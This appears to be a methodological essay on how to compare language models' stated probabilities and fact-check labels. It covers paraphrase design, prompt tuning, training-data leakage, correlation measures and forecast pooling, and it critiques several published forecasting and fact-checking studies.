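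Changing the answer format can have a much larger effect than rewording. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five methods, including forced choices and exchange rates. Three of the eight models gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance in preferences that distinguished the models depended on the method. Hung estimates that a researcher would need about 38 methods to reach a reliability of 0.80. Preferences may well be less settled than probability judgments, but this result is a good reason not to treat different formats as paraphrases.

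It makes sense to begin with a small pilot, because published figures cannot replace the variances of the particular claims and models being compared. Testing four paraphrases of each of ten claims, with three runs per paraphrase, takes 120 calls per model. This is enough for a rough idea of whether to spend the remaining budget on more wordings or more repeats.

### Paraphrases are not a random sample

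The budget formula treats the paraphrases as random draws from all possible wordings of a claim. In practice, a researcher or a language model writes them, and they tend to resemble one another. There is no list of all possible wordings to sample from, so one could object that a reliability of 0.88 describes an imaginary population.

Similar paraphrases make the interaction between model and wording look smaller than it would be across the sentences that users actually write. Using many prompts does not solve this problem if the prompts share parts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used 36 prompt frames, made by pairing six "evaluation" frames with six "deployment" frames. Treating them as independent draws gave a reliability of 0.629, while accounting for the pairing gave 0.257. Researchers who make 36 paraphrases by combining six openings with six endings should expect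 the same kind of error if they treat the paraphrases as independent.

The crossed design does not depend on random sampling, though. A gap between models that has the same sign on eight different wordings is better evidence than a gap on one, even though it describes only those eight. Li and Ni say that their statistical guarantee covers only the prompts they tested. A study of stated probabilities can likewise limit its findings to the wordings it tested, publish those wordings, and report the gap for each. It can then present any broader claim as a judgment, supported by how varied the wordings are.

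Several people working separately will probably write more varied paraphrases than one person or one model. This is feasible on a large scale, since Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, collected 7,782 reasoning problems that people had paraphrased and checked. Dropping each wording in turn and recalculating the gap between the models shows whether one unusual wording causes the result.

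### Tuning the prompt for each model

Another objection is that a common prompt is unfair because it may suit one model and confuse another, so perhaps each model should get the prompt that works best for it. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue for this when a company is choosing a model for a product, because the company would tune the prompt anyway. They tuned the instructions for five models on eight sets of tasks. The rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.23. With five models and one tuning run each, some of that reordering could be chance. But *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found a similar change among newer models on 559 chess puzzles, where Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark after tuning.

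The argument for tuning prompts to each model works for tasks with right answers, because a prompt that produces more right answers is better. Probabilities for disputed claims or future events can't be checked this way when the question is asked. A researcher could tune on forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known, but the tuned instructions may themselves shift the stated probabilities. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four older models 100 forecasting questions with 38 prompts. Few prompts changed accuracy detectably, but the average distance of the forecasts from 50% ranged from 11.9 points, with a warning against anchoring, to 19.9 points, with an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning. If tuning assigned the first of these prompts to model A and the second to model B, B would seem more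 decisive even if the models were identical.

Tuned prompts are acceptable for comparing two finished products, including their prompts. To learn whether the models themselves disagree, a researcher can add the two tuned prompts as conditions and test both models with each, which shows whether the difference comes from the prompt or the model. The wording of the claim and the conditions under which it counts as true should stay the same, so that tuning changes only the instructions around them.

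## Judging published comparisons

Published comparisons reach different conclusions about how much models agree. Some forecasting studies describe models from competing companies as nearly interchangeable, while a study of fact-checks reports that leading models disagree on most claims. Six questions help a reader judge such results.

1. Did every model judge the same proposition? If not, neither a gap nor a match says much about the models.
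2. Did every model receive the same wording? If not, the gap between models includes the gap between sentences.
3. Did the researchers try several wordings? If not, a model-by-wording interaction could change the result.
4. Did they send each prompt more than once? If not, they may have counted repeat noise as disagreement.
5. Did the models have the same information? If not, one model may simply have read something that another has not.
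6. Does the measure fit the claim? A high correlation, for example, does not show that two models' numbers are close.

### How four studies collected forecasts

Spiro's study of forecasting errors tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The prompt contained the question's title and background, and the model had to reply with only a number.

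Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 4.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, Mistral Large 2512 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each forecast gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Each model made forecasts at three times before each match, with and without web search, and under two instructions, for a total of $104 \times 7 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 8{,}736$ forecasts.

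Aitchison and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. The 113 questions came from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They collected evidence on each question in advance and put it into fixed prompts, so the models apparently worked from the same information.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) includes the largest group of models, with five small ones run on a local computer and ten run on companies' servers. Douven turned 254 questions from Manifold, where people bet play money, into statements such as "The US government will shut down on Monday."

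All four studies gave every model the same text, so differences in wording cannot explain their results. The propositions were mostly clear. Douven's were the least clear, because the prompt included the statement and a date but not the market's detailed rules for settling the bet.

None of the studies systematically reworded the questions. Spiro tried other prompts on some of them and reported similar patterns. Schröder and colleagues varied whether the model predicted the score or the probabilities first, and the average Brier score changed by only 0.0008. The order therefore had little effect on average accuracy, but individual forecasts could still have moved in both directions. Only Aitchison and colleagues collected repeated answers, three from each model on each question.

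### Answers the models may already have known

If a model's training data included the outcome of an event, the model can reproduce that outcome instead of forecasting it. If only some of the models were trained on the outcome, they have unequal information. Spiro's study is highly vulnerable to this problem because it used 2025 models on events going back to 2019.

Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. Removing these 154 questions raised the average error correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro concludes that leaks do not explain the result.

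But the check could hardly have come out differently, because every model's error is close to zero on the flagged questions. Those questions therefore add almost nothing to the variances and covariances used to calculate the correlation. The filter also misses answers that leaked to only one or two of the models, and it removes questions that all three could have answered without a leak.

Douven's approach is better because it compares the date each question resolved with the models' training cutoffs. Of the 254 questions, 94 resolved after 1 September 2025, later than the last training cutoff of any of the 15 models. Douven also compared accuracy before and after each model's cutoff on an original set of 208 questions, which includes 48 of these 94. The 11 models with questions on both sides of their cutoff were right more often about the earlier events, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Leaked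 answers also distorted comparisons between models. The averaged forecast of the small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of the larger ones on the same 208 questions, but 8.9% higher on the 94 recent questions.

Schröder and colleagues avoided leaks entirely by recording every forecast before the match. Their models had equal access to search, but when it was available, individual models used it for between 48% and 100% of their forecasts.

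### How far apart the forecasts were

Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. As shown earlier, errors defined this way can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro contrasts an average correlation of 0.77 among models with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions, because the correlation that unrelated forecasts would produce depends on the questions.

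Spiro's other results make it possible to calculate how far apart the forecasts were. Let $b$ be a model's average error. The variance of its errors is its Brier score minus $b^2$, which gives 0.169 for GPT-4o and 0.156 for Claude. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the gap between their forecasts, $x - y$. The average squared gap is therefore

$$E[(x-y)^2] = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\sigma_x\sigma_y + (b_x - b_y)^2$$

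GPT-4o and Claude have an error correlation of 0.822 and average errors of 0.118 and 0.071. The formula gives 0.060, and taking the square root gives a typical gap of about 25 percentage points. The typical gap for the other two pairs is nearly 30 points.

Gaps of this size do not fit Spiro's description of the three models as "a single oracle with noise". The calculation gives large gaps extra weight, and leaks to individual models may have widened some of them, but a user who consulted all three would still often have seen clearly different numbers. The description does fit the direction of their average errors, since all three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points.

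The World Cup forecasts really were close. Schröder and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.943 between the models' probabilities, which avoids the artefact because it doesn't involve outcomes. They also report that averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0047 over the average model's. This gain equals the models' average squared distance from the pooled forecast, summed over the three possible results, by the identity for pooled forecasts. That is about 0.0016 per result, and its square root is 0.04, so a model was typically about 4 percentage points from the pooled probability of a given result. Two models were typically about 6 points apart.

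The correlation depends on the matches as well as the models. The three probabilities for a match always average one third, so all the models have the same mean. If they also have the same standard deviation $s$, and typically differ by $d$, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2s^2}$$

With $d = 6$ points, a correlation of 0.94 implies that the probabilities vary by about 18 points, which is plausible for a tournament with many clear favourites. If the teams in every match had been well matched and the probabilities had varied by only 5 points, the same 6-point gaps would have given a correlation of 0.28. The gap is therefore the more useful result, though some of it may be repeat noise.

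### A thousand claims from users

Lenz, which runs a fact-checking service, produced the fact-checking study and published both versions itself. It has an interest in showing that one chatbot's verdict is not enough, but it also published the data for others to check.

For version 1.0 of *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) had five systems label 1,000 recent user-submitted claims "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False", without explanation. The systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro with search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their labels were not unanimous on 67% of the claims.

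Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (revised version 1.1, July 2026) used new claims and five labels with short definitions: "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False". Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5 all had access to search and gave reasons before their verdicts. They disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims for which Lenz had answers from all five.

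Lenz rewrites each user's claim as a neutral sentence and adds a date, and every system received the same text. Some sentences still allow more than one reading. "Chickens existed before chicken eggs existed" received one "True", two "Mixed", one "Mostly False" and one "False". The answer depends on whether "chicken egg" means an egg laid by a chicken or one containing a chicken, so the systems may have judged different propositions.

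The headline figures also count a claim as a split unless all five systems agree, which is a demanding standard. In version 1.1, the five systems split on 63% of claims by this standard, yet two systems gave the same label on 63% of claims, averaged over the ten possible pairs.

Each system judged each claim only once, so random variation between runs may have caused some of the splits. If five copies of a single model each gave their usual label 90% of the time, all five would match on only about $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of claims, and a researcher would report that "the models" disagree on 41%. In version 1.1, Fable 5 also returned no valid answer to 145 claims, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied nearly all the missing verdicts under Fable 5's name.

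### Labels without clear boundaries

Two models can share a judgment and still choose different labels. Suppose a company says its new trains have halved journey times, and both models put the reduction at 20%. One might choose "Misleading" because journeys did become shorter, and the other "False" because 20% is not half. The prompt for version 1.0 did not define the boundary between these labels, so Jordanov's method records a disagreement even though the models agree about every fact.

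"Misleading" does not belong on a scale from true to false. A company that reports a 50% rise in profit may be telling the truth while leaving out that profit had collapsed the year before. One model could label this claim "True" and another "Misleading", and both labels would be correct.

The systems used the labels very differently. The table shows, for two of them, the share of claims that received each label in version 1.0.

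| System | True | Mostly True | Misleading | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 26% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 3% | 3% | 40% |
| Largest possible overlap | 38% | 3% | 3% | 17% |

The overlaps add up to 61%, so these two systems had to differ on at least 39% of claims. They actually differed on 47%, so their different label frequencies made most of the disagreement unavoidable. Those frequencies may differ because the systems set different boundaries between labels or because they hold different beliefs about the claims, and Jordanov acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations. A researcher could separate them by asking each system for the probability of a precisely defined proposition.

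The definitions in version 1.1 helped only partly. A "Mostly True" claim is largely accurate with minor caveats, and a "Mixed" claim has both accurate and inaccurate elements. A long claim with one small mistake fits both definitions. Sonar Deep Research used the three middle labels for 56% of claims, while Gemini used them for 16%.

Many of the recorded splits were also small. In 400 of the 632 splits in version 1.1, the labels furthest apart were neighbours on the scale, such as "True" and "Mostly True". In the other 232, or 23% of all claims, they were at least two steps apart. Only 34 claims, or 3%, received both "True" and "False".

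Lenz Research argues that every split implies at least one mistake, since only one label can be correct for each claim. This argument holds only if the labels are mutually exclusive, and Lenz Research concedes that a nuanced claim may reasonably fit more than one.

### Systems with and without search

Version 1.0 combined three systems without search and two with it, although users had submitted all the claims after mid-February 2026. A model without search has no information about events after its training data ends, so it may differ from a model with search simply because it lacks a news report.

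The two versions of Gemini 3 Pro give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They share the same underlying model but gave different labels on 25% of claims. Running a third version without search on the same claims would have shown how much of that 25% was repeat noise.

The share of claims rated both "True" and "False" fell from 21% in version 1.0 to 3% in version 1.1. Giving every system access to search may have caused much of this drop, but Lenz changed the models, claims, labels and instructions at the same time. Because of these changes, the two headline figures, 67% and 63%, do not show a trend either.

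Each system used its own search tool and could find different pages, so search did not give them all the same information. In 39 of the 5,000 runs, a system cited Lenz's website. In ten of those, the system cited Lenz's verdict on the claim in question.

The study still shows that someone who puts a claim of this kind to two of the systems will often get different labels, but seldom directly opposite ones. It does not establish that the systems disagree about the facts of most claims.

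| Question | Spiro | Schröder and colleagues | Aitchison and colleagues | Douven | Lenz Research, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proposition? | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but without the market's rules | Not always |
| Same wording? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several wordings? | On some questions | Two instructions | No | No | No |
| Repeated answers? | No | No | Three | No | No |
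| Equal information? | No, because of leaks | Equal access to search, unequal use | Apparently | No leaks on 94 questions, but different cutoffs | Different search tools |
| Suitable measure? | Not for similarity of forecasts | Yes, if read with the size of the gaps | Yes | Yes, for pooled accuracy | Unanimity overstates disagreement |

### Why forecasts look alike and verdicts look split

The forecasting and fact-checking studies would give different impressions even if the models agreed equally well in both, partly because their questions differ. A World Cup match has a fixed set of possible results and often a clear favourite, while Lenz's users ask about obscure details, recent news and loosely worded generalisations.

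The answer format matters as well. Suppose that five models give percentages that scatter around a shared value with a standard deviation of 4 points, about as closely as the World Cup forecasts. On average, the highest and lowest of the five are then 9.3 points apart. Now replace each percentage with one of five labels, each covering 20 points. There are four boundaries between labels. If the shared values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance that a boundary falls between the highest and lowest answers is about

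$$\frac{4 \times 9.3}{100} \approx 37\%$$

So the models' verdicts differ on more than a third of the claims, even though nearly everyone would call their forecasts similar and every model uses the same boundaries. If the boundaries differed between models, the share would be higher still.

The choice of measure can widen the contrast between studies or remove it. Lenz Research's version 1.1 verdicts have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, using a form of alpha that allows for the order of the labels. Spiro's average error correlation is also 0.77. Lenz Research describes its result as "far from interchangeable judgement", while Spiro takes 0.77 to mean that the models are practically one forecaster. The two measures are not comparable, so neither description follows from the number alone. Spiro's forecasts were four to five times as far apart in percentage points as the World Cup forecasts,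 although the respective figures of 0.77 and 0.943 both look high.

### What real agreement is evidence for

If a comparison passes all six questions and the models still agree, whether their agreement makes the claim more credible depends on why they agree. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and five models each classify 80% of true claims and 80% of false claims correctly. If one model classifies the claim as true, the odds that it is true become 4 to 1. If all five do and their errors are independent, the odds become $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1.

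Now suppose that on half of all claims the five models repeat one common source, which is also right 80% of the time. On the other half they judge independently. The odds after five concurring verdicts are

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8^5}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^5} \approx 5.6$$

Agreement from four more models raises the probability from 80%, after a single verdict, to 85%. Unanimity is weak evidence here because a mistake in the models' common source would produce it just as easily as the truth would.

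Shared training data could cause correlated errors across models. Companies train their models on large parts of the same public internet, so a popular misconception may reach all of them. Spiro suggests shared training data, similar fine-tuning and similar network designs as causes, but leaves separating their effects to future work.

Spiro's most direct evidence is that, across five topics, the models' average errors correlated at 0.87 with those of Metaculus forecasters on questions that had resolved before the release of ChatGPT. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it covers only five topics and both groups' errors are calculated against largely the same outcomes. If unusually few of the events in a topic happened, both groups would look too confident of "yes".

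In Jordanov's study, the two versions of Gemini gave the same label on 75% of claims, while no other pair exceeded 65%. Gemini with search matched Sonar Pro, which also searches, on only 58%. Having the same underlying model thus seems to have mattered more than both having search. However, two versions of Gemini are an extreme case of shared training, and some of their agreement comes from both seldom using the middle labels.

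Models can also acquire a common source after training. When search was available in the World Cup study, the models' written reasons mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often. Seven models that use the same bookmakers' odds will produce similar forecasts. Such forecasts may be very good. Gemini's late forecasts with search were about as accurate as the bookmakers' odds, with Brier scores of 0.497 and 0.498 respectively. But a user who has already seen the odds learns little from these forecasts.

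Agreement may show that a claim is clear-cut without showing that it is true. In version 1.1 of the Lenz study, each of the five systems also rated its confidence from 1 to 10. All five chose the same label on 64% of the claims for which every rating was 9 or 10, but on only 14% of those for which at least one rating was 6 or lower. A fact-checker can use disagreement and low confidence to decide which claims need more work. The study has no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it cannot show how often a confident, unanimous verdict was wrong.

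### What pooling gains

Forecasting studies report that averaging models' forecasts improves accuracy. Averaging would not help if the models agreed completely, so these results limit how far one can treat several models as one.

Spiro estimates that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula gives slightly less:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

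The benefit looks negligible because much of the error comes from uncertainty about the event itself, which averaging cannot remove. By this formula, three calibrated models with uncorrelated forecasts, as in the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.81, would be worth even less.

Spiro's three models disagreed enough that pooling their forecasts would probably have helped. Their average Brier score was 0.175, and the identity for pooled forecasts implies that a simple average of the three would have scored about 0.150, better than the best single model, Claude, at 0.161. The pooled forecast would still have been about 11 points too high on average, because errors in the same direction do not cancel. It would also have scored worse than Metaculus's human forecasters, who scored 0.084.

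The gain was much smaller where the forecasts were closer together. In the World Cup study, pooling improved the Brier score by 0.0047. Single models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, while a forecast that gives each result a probability of one third scores 0.667. The pooled forecast was not significantly better than any of the seven models.

Choosing models that differ can help more than adding forecasts from similar ones. Aitchison and colleagues found that the best way to divide five forecasts per question among their models was to take two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1,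 because similar models could replace them.

A loss of 1.7 points is roughly the effect of giving the actual outcome 80% instead of 81% on every question. The researchers also used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 combinations and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. On new questions, the advantage would probably be smaller, and a different model might be the hardest to replace.

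Simple averaging did less well when Douven tested ways of combining forecasts on new questions. On the 94 questions without leaks, the plain average of 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Every individual model also scored worse than 0.25. Douven then trained a logistic regression, which gives each model a weight, and a small neural network to combine the forecasts, using 160 older questions. The logistic regression scored 0.241 and the neural network scored 0.264.

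Douven attributes the improvement to differences between the models' errors. Part of it may simply come from the programs learning to discount the models' forecasts and stay closer to 50%. For example, a formula that Douven derived from the neural network uses only the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, and always gives a probability between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243, almost as well as the logistic regression with all 15 models.

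Caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the logistic regression also ranked the questions better. In pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, it gave the first a higher probability 63% of the time. The plain average did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. With only 94 questions, though, the logistic regression's lead of 0.009 over always answering 50% could easily be luck.

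People who traded on the same questions still did much better than the models. On the 208 original questions, the plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.266, while Manifold's prices at the latest training cutoff scored 0.132. Douven contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and others, in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That experiment had only 31 questions, and its human forecasters did not trade repeatedly, as people in a market can when new information arrives.
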